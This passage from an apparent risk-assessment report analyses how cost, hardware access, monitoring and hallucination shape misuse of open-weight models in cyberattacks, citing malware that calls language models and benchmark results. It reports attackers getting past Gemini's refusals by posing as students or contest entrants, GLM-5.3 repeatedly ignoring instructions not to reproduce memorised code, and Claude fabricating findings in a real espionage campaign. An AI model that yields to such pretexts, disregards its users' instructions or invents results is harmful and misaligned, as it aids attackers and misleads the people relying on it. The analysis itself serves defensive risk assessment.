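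Running costs may become a larger part of an attempt's total cost as models take over more of the work. In the ransomware scenario, each attempt took four to five days of a person's time, so the price of running the model made little difference. But in one of Anthropic's tests, which Blanco describes, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack within a day, with less than an hour of an expert's attention. At $100 an hour, the expert's time would cost less than $100. If attackers could regularly save that much labour, the price of running the model would matter much more.

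### Will falling prices erase the differences?

Model prices tend to fall, and open models keep catching up. If several equally capable models are almost free a year from now, today's price differences may seem unimportant. A Lawfare article predicts that everyone will be able to run a Mythos-class model on a desktop computer. It calls trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on better security.

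The objection is strongest where checking or other labour makes up most of the cost. With $10 checks, an attempt at AISI's easier tasks costs 2.2 times as much with Opus 4.5 as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If both models' prices fell by 90%, that ratio would fall to 1.1. But when a computer can check the results for almost nothing, the ratio is 45 and stays there if both prices fall by the same percentage, so the person with the cheaper model can still make 45 times as many attempts for the same money.

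Prices also don't fall steadily. GLM-5.3 costs about 55% more per task than GLM-5.2 in Artificial Analysis's tests, and overfeed.news reported that Z.ai had raised its prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. New abilities often appear first in expensive models, as with Mythos Preview, so price differences may be largest for the newest and most dangerous kinds of work. Someone trying to exploit a software flaw before people install the fix also can't wait a year for a cheaper model.

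If falling prices do erase the differences, each new release will add less marginal risk, but the absolute risk will be higher because everybody can afford more attempts. Lawfare's argument is therefore a good reason to invest in security but a weaker one to ignore a new model's price, because defenders need time to prepare and a model that is unusually cheap for its ability leaves them less time.

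### Low prices for defenders

Defenders benefit from cheap models too. Semgrep, a company that sells software for finding security flaws in code, tested how well models did this defensive work. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* includes these results:

| Model | Share of flaws found | Share of reports that were correct | Cost per real flaw found |
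|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.3% | 68.0% | $1.04 |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.9% | 81.6% | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% | $0.02 |

GLM-5.3 found about as many flaws as Opus 4.8 at a seventh of the cost per flaw. DeepSeek V4 Flash was even cheaper, but it found less than half as many, and its low price does not help with flaws it cannot find. GLM-5.3 was slightly worse than its predecessor at finding flaws, although it is far better at building attacks, so progress in one kind of security work does not guarantee progress in another.

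The savings look smaller once somebody has to check the reports. If checking cost $10 per report, each real flaw would cost about $12.40 with GLM-5.3 and $15.75 with Opus 4.8. More of the remaining difference comes from Opus 4.8's false alarms than from its price.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. The Next Web reports that he thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

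Anthropic agrees that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but it prefers to give them a head start. It first made Mythos Preview available only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. An open release gives attackers and defenders the same ability at the same time and price.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more from that probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they find. A cheap model lowers the cost of finding a flaw but does not make a hospital install updates any sooner, and Epoch's Firefox results suggest that attackers can use the published fix in the meantime. Defenders are better placed when software updates itself within hours, or when developers find and remove flaws before release.

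## Who can run the model, and which models attackers choose

A low price per attempt helps only someone who can get the model running. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can hold it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, the developer's decision to make a model available, from access, which depends on whether a particular person can use it.

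"Beyond Benchmark Scores" divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (the software and skill a person needs) and utility (whether the model suits the job). For example, Hungarian isn't one of the eight languages Llama 3.1 officially supports, so a scammer who wants letters in Hungarian would probably do better with DeepSeek V3, which does support it, even if the two models scored the same on an English-language test.

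### Four ways to run an open model

| | Hardware and money | Skill | Who can see the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own laptop or phone | Nothing extra, but only small models fit | Low, with a free app | Nobody |
| Own server | About $256,000 in chips for GLM-5.2, plus the rest of the machine, electricity and cooling | High | Nobody, though the purchase may leave a trail |
| Rented chips | About $16 an hour for GLM-5.2 | Fairly high | The cloud company knows the account, the payment and the hours, but doesn't normally read the requests |
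| Hosting service | A charge per token | Low | The service can log requests and close the account |

The figures for GLM-5.2 follow from its size. Its roughly 750 billion parameters take up 750 gigabytes at eight bits each. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights, which brings the total to 900 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them are enough. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe also says eight are needed. An H200 cost about $32,000 in early 2025.

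The rental figure assumes $2 per chip per hour, and H200s may cost more. At this rate, renting the chips around the clock would take nearly two years to cost as much as buying the server. A person with $10,000 could not buy the server but could rent one for 625 hours, or almost four weeks. The rental price therefore matters far more to small groups than the purchase price.

Kimi K3 needs about twice as much hardware. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, a machine-written news article, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and 1.4 terabytes, which is consistent with four bits per parameter. With the extra 20%, the model needs about 1.7 terabytes, more than eight H200s can hold. The chips for two eight-H200 servers would cost about $512,000, and the owner would have to make the servers work as one machine.

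At the other extreme, gpt-oss-20b runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Once the user has downloaded it, it needs no account, payment or internet connection. It is much weaker than GLM-5.2, but it may be the best model that someone without money or technical skill can run unobserved.

A good interface can matter as much as hardware. Solaiman and colleagues point out that setting up an open model without one takes technical knowledge, while a well-designed app lets people without that knowledge do technical work. They give the example of deepfake apps built on image models, which people have used to make sexual images of others, including minors, without their consent. Most of the apps' users could have done little with the model weights alone. Building an app around a model increases the number of people who can misuse it without changing the model's evaluation scores.

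### How soon frontier ability reaches a laptop

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a person with one high-end gaming graphics card could run a model as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier. Solaiman and colleagues cite an older example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which runs on a phone and scored about as well on benchmarks as GPT-3.5, a model about a year and a half older.

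These comparisons use general benchmarks, which may overstate how capable small models are. A small model stores fewer facts, which helps to explain why gpt-oss-20b gave more wrong answers than the larger version. Small models may also fall further behind on long hacking tasks. The open models closest to the frontier in hacking, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both need servers. AISI's gap of four to seven months therefore applies to people who can rent chips or use a hosting service, and somebody with only a laptop is further behind.

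Compression narrows the difference, and Saxe expects compressed and trimmed versions of GLM-5.2 to lower attackers' costs. But even a four-bit version would need about 28 times as much memory as the laptop has. Compression can also make a model less capable, according to Solaiman and colleagues.

### Malware that contains a model's name

None of this would matter much if misusers always picked the highest-scoring model. The best evidence about their choices comes from malicious programs that send requests to a language model while running, because these programs usually contain the model's name. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes four of the programs below, and the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes PROMPTSPY.

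| Program | Model | Where the model ran | Used in real attacks? | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct (open) | Hugging Face's hosting service | Yes, against Ukraine | Unknown |
| PromptLock | gpt-oss-20b (open) | Locally | No, academic prototype | Published by its makers |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash (closed) | Google's service | No, experimental | Unknown |
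| PROMPTSPY | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | Google's service | Unclear | Unknown |
| QUIETVAULT | Whatever AI tools the victim had installed | Through the victim's own tools | Yes | Probably convenience |

LameHug came to light in July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, investigated emails sent to government bodies in the name of a ministry official. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, reports that the team linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russian special services control. The notice doesn't name the model, but The Hacker News (2025) quotes CERT-UA as identifying it, and Google Threat Intelligence Group named the same model after its own analysis.

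The Qwen model had 32 billion parameters, and stronger open models were available by then. The model only had to write one-line commands that collected information about a computer and copied documents from it, and a higher-scoring model could hardly have done this better. Google thinks the attackers probably used stolen access tokens, so somebody else may have paid. If so, both the adaptation cost and the running cost in the risk formula would have been close to zero.

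APT28 presumably had the money to run a small model privately. Instead, it used stolen tokens to access a service that could see its requests and disable the tokens. Perhaps the group judged the risk acceptable because the tokens identified someone else as the user, but nobody outside the group knows.

PromptLock caused alarm in August 2025, when the security company ESET announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) explains that ESET had found copies on VirusTotal, a website for checking suspicious files, but had not seen it used in real attacks. Researchers at New York University then contacted the company and said the program was theirs.

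Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ransomware 3.0* that they used open models because commercial providers block ransomware requests and may suspend the account, while anyone with ordinary hardware can download an open model and run it without depending on another company. These reasons concern access and visibility rather than performance. They are weak evidence about which models criminals choose, because the researchers wanted to find out how low the barrier was and so had reason to choose a model that many people could run.

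Both Gemini programs called light, inexpensive models. PROMPTFLUX requested whichever version of Gemini 1.5 Flash was newest, so it would keep working when Google retired an old one. QUIETVAULT, which stole passwords and access tokens from software developers, used AI tools already on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Its author didn't need to choose a model, pay for one or find somewhere to run it.

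Of the five programs, only QUIETVAULT could have used the strongest model available at the time, and only by luck. The programs gave their models narrow tasks, for which a reliable and convenient model was good enough.

### Attackers who accept being watched

For research and programming, many attackers use closed models from companies that monitor how their models are used. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea were using Gemini at every stage of their operations. When Gemini refused a request, some pretended to be students or contestants in a hacking competition, which sometimes worked.

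Monitoring has exposed some attackers. An Iranian group known as TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a program that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used what it learned to disrupt the group's campaign. If the group had used a private model, even a much worse one, it would not have revealed this information to Google.

By May 2026 attackers were working hard to get access to the best closed models. Google observed one Chinese-linked group trying to automate the creation of premium accounts, and another using software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts so that several people can share them. Higher ability evidently mattered to these groups, since they could have used a free open model much more easily.

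These accounts also complicate price comparisons between open and closed models. An attacker who exploits free trials or stolen access pays little or nothing per token, however high the list price. A closed model may then be cheaper for that attacker than an open model on rented chips, at least until the company closes the account, and the attacker's main burden is the effort of replacing accounts.

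Other attackers have used open models from the DeepSeek family or bought ready-made tools. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malicious software. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. The groups may have chosen DeepSeek for its price or to avoid monitoring by American companies. The second reason would apply even if they used DeepSeek's own service.

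Criminals with less skill can subscribe to AI tools on underground forums. Google found that sellers copy ordinary software businesses by putting advertisements in the free version and charging for extra features. Nearly every notable tool offered help with phishing. Buyers may not know or care which model a tool uses, so the seller's choice of model matters more than the buyer's.

The cases suggest that attackers choose a model that is good enough for the task and then look for the easiest way to get it. Almost any model is good enough to write a one-line command, so attackers use whichever is most convenient. They put up with more trouble and surveillance when they want to find an unknown software flaw, because few models are good enough for that. A difference in score therefore affects their choice mainly when the weaker model can't do the job reliably.

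### What the record leaves out

Google can search its own logs for misuse of Gemini, but nobody has such logs for a model on a criminal's server. Suppose 100 groups use closed models and another 100 run open models privately. If companies catch 30 of the groups using closed models and investigators find two of those using open models, closed models will account for 94% of known cases, even though both kinds are equally popular.

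Investigators can find out about private use when they capture an attacker's computer or when the malware contains the name of its model, as LameHug did. They usually can't when someone uses a model to write an ordinary program. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident from the style of the code that the criminals had used an AI model. It didn't believe the model was Gemini, but it could not say which one it was.

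The record also contains little about people whom monitoring discouraged. A group that avoided Gemini because it feared exposure would not appear in Google's logs, so we can't tell from the logs how many attackers would welcome a private alternative.

### Does private access remove the main obstacle?

Saxe thinks there are many such attackers. Before GLM-5.2, he argues, attackers could use fake accounts to reach the best models and get them to help, but the companies running those models kept records. If a company later discovered the misuse, it could see the attackers' methods, goals and targets. In his view, the danger of exposure discouraged attackers from using AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He thinks GLM-5.2 removed that danger because it was comparable to the best models and attackers could run it privately.

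He also expects criminals to set up underground hosting services for open models, just as they already trade in malware and stolen passwords. Such a service would solve most of the hardware problem. If 50 customers shared a server that cost $16 an hour, each would pay 32 cents an hour plus the operator's profit. None of them would need to know how to set up the model.

The logic is strong for groups like TEMP.Zagros, which lost a campaign partly because Google could read its requests. Lee (2026) likewise argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. A government also has far less power over an open model such as GLM-5.2, which nobody could disable for every user. By contrast, Anthropic disabled two of its models for every customer in June 2026, after the US government restricted foreign access to them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and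 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Saxe's claim about the model's ability is weaker. He cites users who consider GLM-5.2 as good as GPT-5.5, or nearly as good, but it solved far fewer of CAISI's hacking puzzles. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) is a more realistic test, because Irregular ran the model on its own machines, much as an attacker would. GLM-5.2 did well on short technical tasks but didn't complete any of the multi-stage attack scenarios. It often finished the early steps and then failed to build on them. Closed models with similar overall ability, such as Claude Opus 4.6, did better on complete attacks. These results count against Saxe's claim because he thinks GLM-5.2 differs from earlier open models in its ability to do long, independent work.

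This objection is much weaker now. GLM-5.3 later completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, and according to Park, Kimi K3 completed AISI's entire 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Even if Saxe was wrong about GLM-5.2, his claim may have been only a month or two early.

A reader commenting on his article had seen less sign of attackers using DeepSeek's V4 models than Anthropic's Claude Code, even though the V4 models were already powerful at text-based tasks. The reader suggests that large models are still hard to deploy and that outside hosting services are risky for attackers because they monitor their customers. If so, publishing the weights removes only part of the obstacle, and attackers' use of these models depends largely on whether the underground hosting services appear.

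The operators of those services could read customers' requests, just as Anthropic can, and could use them for blackmail or hand them to the police. A cautious group would still want its own server, and would again need the money and skill to run it. Saxe's argument is therefore most convincing for state agencies and rich criminal gangs, and less so for a lone amateur, who may be better off with a weak model on a laptop.

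His view would gain support if police seized a server that was selling access to a model like GLM-5.3, or if researchers found underground advertisements for such a service at a stable price. It would also gain support if more malware sent its requests to private servers instead of to Google or Hugging Face, or if skilled groups disappeared from the logs of closed models while their attacks continued, although better fake accounts would produce that last pattern too.

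If investigators kept finding shared Claude and Gemini accounts on attackers' computers a year after equally capable open models came out, that would count against him. Google's observations of such accounts in May 2026 don't settle the matter, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 about a month later. The lack of any serious attack publicly linked to GLM-5.3 by early October doesn't settle it either. Captured computers and servers would be much better evidence than companies' logs, because they would show what attackers run when they think nobody is watching.

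## How often the model is wrong, and whether the user can tell

An attacker who has a model running still has to decide which of its answers to trust. Two models can answer the same share of test questions correctly even if one declines to answer when it lacks the information and the other makes something up.

### Accuracy, hallucination and consistency

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer rather than a partial one or "I don't know". Consistency is the chance that it gets a repeated task right every time.

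*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and hallucination with 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke. The right answer is 24.8. The grader counts 25 as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong. The models cannot search the web and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

The first three rows below come from that paper. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

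| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and the final one ignores partial answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5 have the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found a wider gap between two older open-weight models that are small enough to run on a laptop. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama described 30% incorrectly and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

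A low hallucination rate does not make a model's answers trustworthy. Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest rate in the table, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong because it knew so few of the facts. Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer, but there are few such questions. The final column, which depends on both accuracy and the hallucination rate, matters most to a user who can't check the answers.

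Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current test, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough for a phone, is third at 8%. It probably answers far fewer questions correctly than Gemini, but it seldom gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The Decoder reported that in the first round of results, accuracy rose with a model's size but the hallucination rate did not. General ability is also a poor guide to reliability. Jackson and colleagues found that the old open model Llama 3.1 405B did better on the combined score for accuracy and hallucination than the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking.

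*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on consistency. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers calculated that these five would succeed in all of 16 attempts at a group, four at each question, 85.8% of the time on average.

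Small differences between models on a single try became large when every attempt had to succeed. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, went from 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind. The test exaggerates how unreliable the models are in everyday use, because it includes only questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A hacker or fraudster mostly needs text and code, where the models were more consistent.

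Running a model more cheaply can also make it less consistent. When Gemini 4 Carbon did less reasoning before it answered, the share of questions it got right on all 16 attempts fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. Gemini 4 Neon's score did not fall, although its reasoning shrank from about 9,900 tokens per answer to about 800. A risk estimate that combines the price of a model's cheapest setting with the score from its most expensive one will therefore be too high for some models.

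### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. If a person's birthday never appears in that text, the model cannot work it out, because no pattern links names to dates and the 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one.

The paper proves that some errors are unavoidable at this stage, even if every statement in the training text is true. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones, and label a statement true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If this procedure mislabels a share *m* of the mixture, the model's error rate when it writes text of its own is at least

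2*m* − V/E − δ

where V/E is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching real frequencies. For birthdays V/E is tiny, and the researchers argue that δ is usually small after the first stage. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore often write false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

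The second stage ought to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

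Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 questions, all correctly, and declines the rest. Model B gives the same 50 correct answers, guesses at the other questions and gets five of them right. B scores 55% and A scores 50%. Someone who can't check the answers can rely on all of A's, but 45 of B's are false and look like the other 55. An assessor who reads only the scores would rank B as more dangerous, but A is probably more dangerous in this user's hands.

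The proposed remedy is to state a confidence level *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *t* is 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should decline, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Answering raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above *t*.

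This account explains why developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how much of any particular model's hallucination comes from that incentive. GPT-5's results fit the account, since the model was told to abstain if unsure but still guessed wrongly on 81% of the questions it could not answer. Hallucination rates can also change quickly. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated frequently despite its high accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 models now have the two lowest rates on the test. Some graders have also become stricter. In its version of a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

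Misuse often involves obscure, specialised subjects, on which models are least reliable. *PhantomBench* (2026) points out that models invent more about topics that are rare in their training data, and that people consult a model on these topics because they lack expertise. Filtering dangerous texts out of the training data makes a topic rarer, so a filtered model might confidently state falsehoods about it. This could hinder a novice more than a refusal would, since a refusal at least prompts them to look elsewhere.

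### When checking is easy

Errors matter little when the user can find them quickly and at little expense. For example, a user can run code to see whether it fails, or try a password to see whether it works. If a program can test a thousand attempts overnight, 990 failures are a small nuisance. In such cases, the checking cost v in the risk formula is close to zero.

Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that most hacking benchmarks score attacks on whether they worked, regardless of method.

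A laboratory experiment takes longer to show that something is wrong, and a failed one may not reveal which step caused the failure. Even in hacking, a program can't easily check whether a stolen document is valuable or whether a plan for moving through a network is sensible, so someone who understands the subject has to judge.

Wrong answers therefore set novices back the most, and the same model, with the same benchmark score, can give a novice and an expert very different amounts of help. Suppose a model suggests three explanations for a failed experiment and one is right. An expert might dismiss the other two in ten minutes. A novice has to try them one at a time, and if each trial takes two weeks, finding the right one takes four weeks on average.

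Experts can also get better answers in the first place. In CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, a model must produce an input that makes a vulnerable program crash. The CyberGym paper reports that GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3.45% of cases when given the least information about the flaw and 17.12% when given the most. Part of a hacker's skill is knowing what information to give the model, and a beginner who leaves it out may succeed only about a fifth as often.

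### Errors over a long attack

Even a small error rate per step can make a model fail often at a task with many steps. Breaking completely into AISI's simulated company network takes 32 steps. If the steps are equally hard and independent of each other, and all must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the attack in about 72% of attempts (0.99³²). At 95% per step, it completes about 19%.

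Whether the attacker or the model detects a failed step matters even more. The table shows the chance of completing all 32 steps if the attacker can retry each visibly failed step once.

| Reliability per step | No failures noticed | Half noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | 85% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 19% | 43% | 92% |

A model that is right 95% of the time and always detects its failures is more useful than one that is right 99% of the time and never detects them. Hallucinations move a model towards the left of the table, because nobody retries a task that the model has wrongly reported as a success.

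Real steps vary in difficulty, and the models in AISI's tests tended to get stuck at particular obstacles, but the calculation still helps in interpreting results. Kimi K3 completed this network in one of ten attempts, the success rate expected of a model that is 93% reliable at every step. Raising that reliability to 98% would increase the chance of a complete attack to about 52%, so a modest improvement on short tasks could make a model that succeeds occasionally succeed regularly.

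### False alarms in a search for flaws

When a model searches for something rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false reports than real finds. Suppose a model examines 10,000 places in a program's code, 100 of which contain a real flaw, and catches 90 of the flaws. If it also raises a false alarm at 5% of the 9,900 harmless places, it produces 495 false reports, and somebody has to check an average of 6.5 reports for each real flaw it catches. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it produces 99 false reports, and the average falls to 2.1.

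The third row of the table adds a weaker model that finds only 60 of the flaws.

| Flaws caught | False-alarm rate | Reports per real flaw | Real flaws found in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 6.5 | 15 |
| 90% | 1% | 2.1 | 48 |
| 60% | 1% | 2.7 | 38 |

A tester who counts only the flaws each model finds would rank a model that finds 60 of 100 flaws below one that finds 90 but raises more false alarms. But an attacker with time to check only 100 reports would find 38 flaws with the first model and 15 with the second. If a computer could check every report, the attacker would find 60 flaws with the first model and 90 with the second.

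Semgrep's tests suggest that current models do better than this example assumes. Even the least accurate model produced fewer than 1.5 reports to check per real flaw. But flaws are probably rarer in ordinary software than in a test set, and the rarer they are, the larger the share of reports that are false alarms.

CyberGym also let AI agents search for new flaws, and the agents produced 759 crashes in 60 software projects. Of these, 35 still occurred in the latest version of the software, and manual checks confirmed nine separate, previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

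The ratio of 84 crashes per confirmed flaw overstates how hard the checking was. The crashes were real, so hallucination doesn't explain the low yield. A computer can also rerun each crash on the latest version with little human help, which would leave 35 for people to examine, or about four per confirmed flaw. At $100 per examination, the labour would cost about $390 per flaw, compared with more than $8,400 if people examined all 759 crashes by hand.

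### Invented findings in a real operation

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which attackers used its model Claude for much of the work. They broke into some of their targets, which included large technology companies and government agencies. But according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

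These two errors would have taken the attackers different amounts of effort to detect. Trying a password takes seconds, although a burst of failed logins on a live system may alert the defenders. Recognising that a "secret" document is already public requires somebody who knows the subject or has time to search. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully, and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

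The account is valuable because it concerns real attackers, but it describes how often Claude was wrong only as "frequently" and "occasionally". That is too vague to compare Claude with another model, or to calculate how many more targets the attackers would have breached with a more truthful one. They still succeeded against some targets despite Claude's errors. Models have also improved since, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have completed multi-stage attacks in simulations despite any errors they made.

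### Right answers by the wrong route

A score can overstate a model's ability if the model reaches correct answers in a way that would not work elsewhere. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular looked for this in GLM-5.3. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked the model to find them. A review of the transcripts found that code the model remembered from training had helped in about 80% of the successful runs examined. The remembered code sometimes gave an early clue and sometimes confirmed what the model had already found.

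Using remembered code broke no rules in that test. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did and used the code to reach correct answers. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is already in the model. Pogorelec adds that Irregular had also seen closed models rely on remembered code.

Remembering a program's original code is much less useful for finding an unknown flaw that has been there from the start, because the original contains the same flaw. GLM-5.3's score on inserted flaws therefore probably overstates how well it would find these original flaws. Memory could be more useful against a recently changed program, where comparing the old and new code may show what the developers fixed or broke.

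Attackers care whether an attack works, not whether the model follows a tester's rules. ExploitBench checked how often a model that reached a milestone had used the flaw the task was about, and the share ranged from 36.4% to 83.1% depending on the model. In the other cases, the model had found a different way in. These cases distort a measurement of how well the model exploits one particular flaw, but a different way in may suit an attacker just as well.

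A score based only on correct answers doesn't measure whether a model follows the user's restrictions. If a criminal tells a model to stay quiet or leave a certain machine alone and it disregards the instruction, it may expose the operation or damage something the criminal wanted intact.

Testers can look for rule-breaking by reading transcripts or having another model read them. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 mentions such a check on one of the company's own programming tests. The check used fixed rules and a language model to detect unauthorised downloads. These checks catch forbidden actions more easily than answers recalled from memory, because a download, unlike recall, leaves a record.

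### Retries, search and second models

Hallucinations would matter less if attackers could remove them with a few extra tokens. The simplest method is to ask again, which works well if errors are random. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model sometimes got right, so asking again could help with those. The rest came from questions the model got wrong all six times.

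Stronger models gained the least from retries. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest in the comparison, got 68.7% of questions right on one try and 83.6% right at least once in four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra went from 97.8% to 97.9%. It repeated nearly all of its few errors, so a user who asked again would mostly get the same mistake and might trust it more because the answers agreed.

A web search can supply facts the model lacks if someone has published them. Kalai and colleagues note that the incentive to guess returns whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. Jackson and colleagues write that a model needs to understand a field's terms and abbreviations to search it well. Search is therefore likely to help most with well-documented subjects and less with the practical details that people in a laboratory learn from each other.

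A second model can check the first one's work. Tencent (2026) describes a system for finding software flaws in which a manager agent tracks missing evidence and crashes that don't match the reported flaw, then assigns further work to other agents. In the invented search for flaws, suppose a second model rejects 80% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the real flaws. Reports per real flaw would fall from 6.5 to 2.2, while the number of flaws found would fall only from 90 to 81. For an attacker short of skilled labour, the time saved on checking reports would outweigh the loss of nine flaws.

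The second model helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. On one spatial question in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed, though they came from three companies. In groups of four questions where at least three models failed, an average of 61% of the failures were on the same question. The expected share would be 43% if each model's failures fell on a random question in the group. A test that runs the code avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

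Users may also notice an error from the way a model phrases its answer. Kelly and colleagues had another model look for signs of doubt in the wrong answers. It found them in 39% of wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates but ranked the developers in the same order. Nobody checked the correct answers for doubt, so Anthropic's models may express more doubt whether they are right or wrong, in which case it would do little to help a user spot errors.

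These methods do the most to reduce a truthful model's advantage in work that a computer can check, where errors already mattered little. Four attempts and a review by a second model could also multiply the running cost by five or more, which is easier to afford with a cheap model. A low price can therefore make up for some hallucination, but not where the user has no reliable way to test the output.

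### Harm from confident errors

Besides wasting the attacker's time, a wrong answer could cause harm that nobody planned. A novice who follows a false instruction might release something dangerous by accident, and a criminal whose ransomware contains a mistake might destroy files that the victim would otherwise have recovered by paying.

The harm formula can include harmful failures by adding their probability times the damage they do. Suppose a truthful model succeeds in 10% of attempts, causing $1,000 of damage each time, and declines the rest. A second model also succeeds in 10%, but in another 30% it gives a false answer that does $200 of damage. The expected harm per attempt is $100 with the truthful model and $160 with the other. The less truthful model could still cause less total harm if its false answers also discouraged most users from trying again.

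Accidents like these are plausible where the activity itself is dangerous, as with explosives or toxic chemicals. They matter much less for phishing, where a bad email usually just fails. Assessors should therefore consider what happens to people who believe the model's false answers before counting a high hallucination rate as a safety feature.

None of the works discussed here directly measures how hallucination rate affects the success of misuse. *AA-Omniscience* measures hallucination on harmless questions, Irregular measured simulated attacks, and Anthropic described fabricated findings in a real attack without counting them. A direct test would give novices and experts models with similar accuracy but different hallucination rates, then compare how often each group completed the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. Half of the participants would also get an automatic checker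 for their results. If the argument about checking is right, the model that hallucinates less should help novices without the checker most and make little difference to experts who have it.

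## What trials with human participants add to benchmark scores

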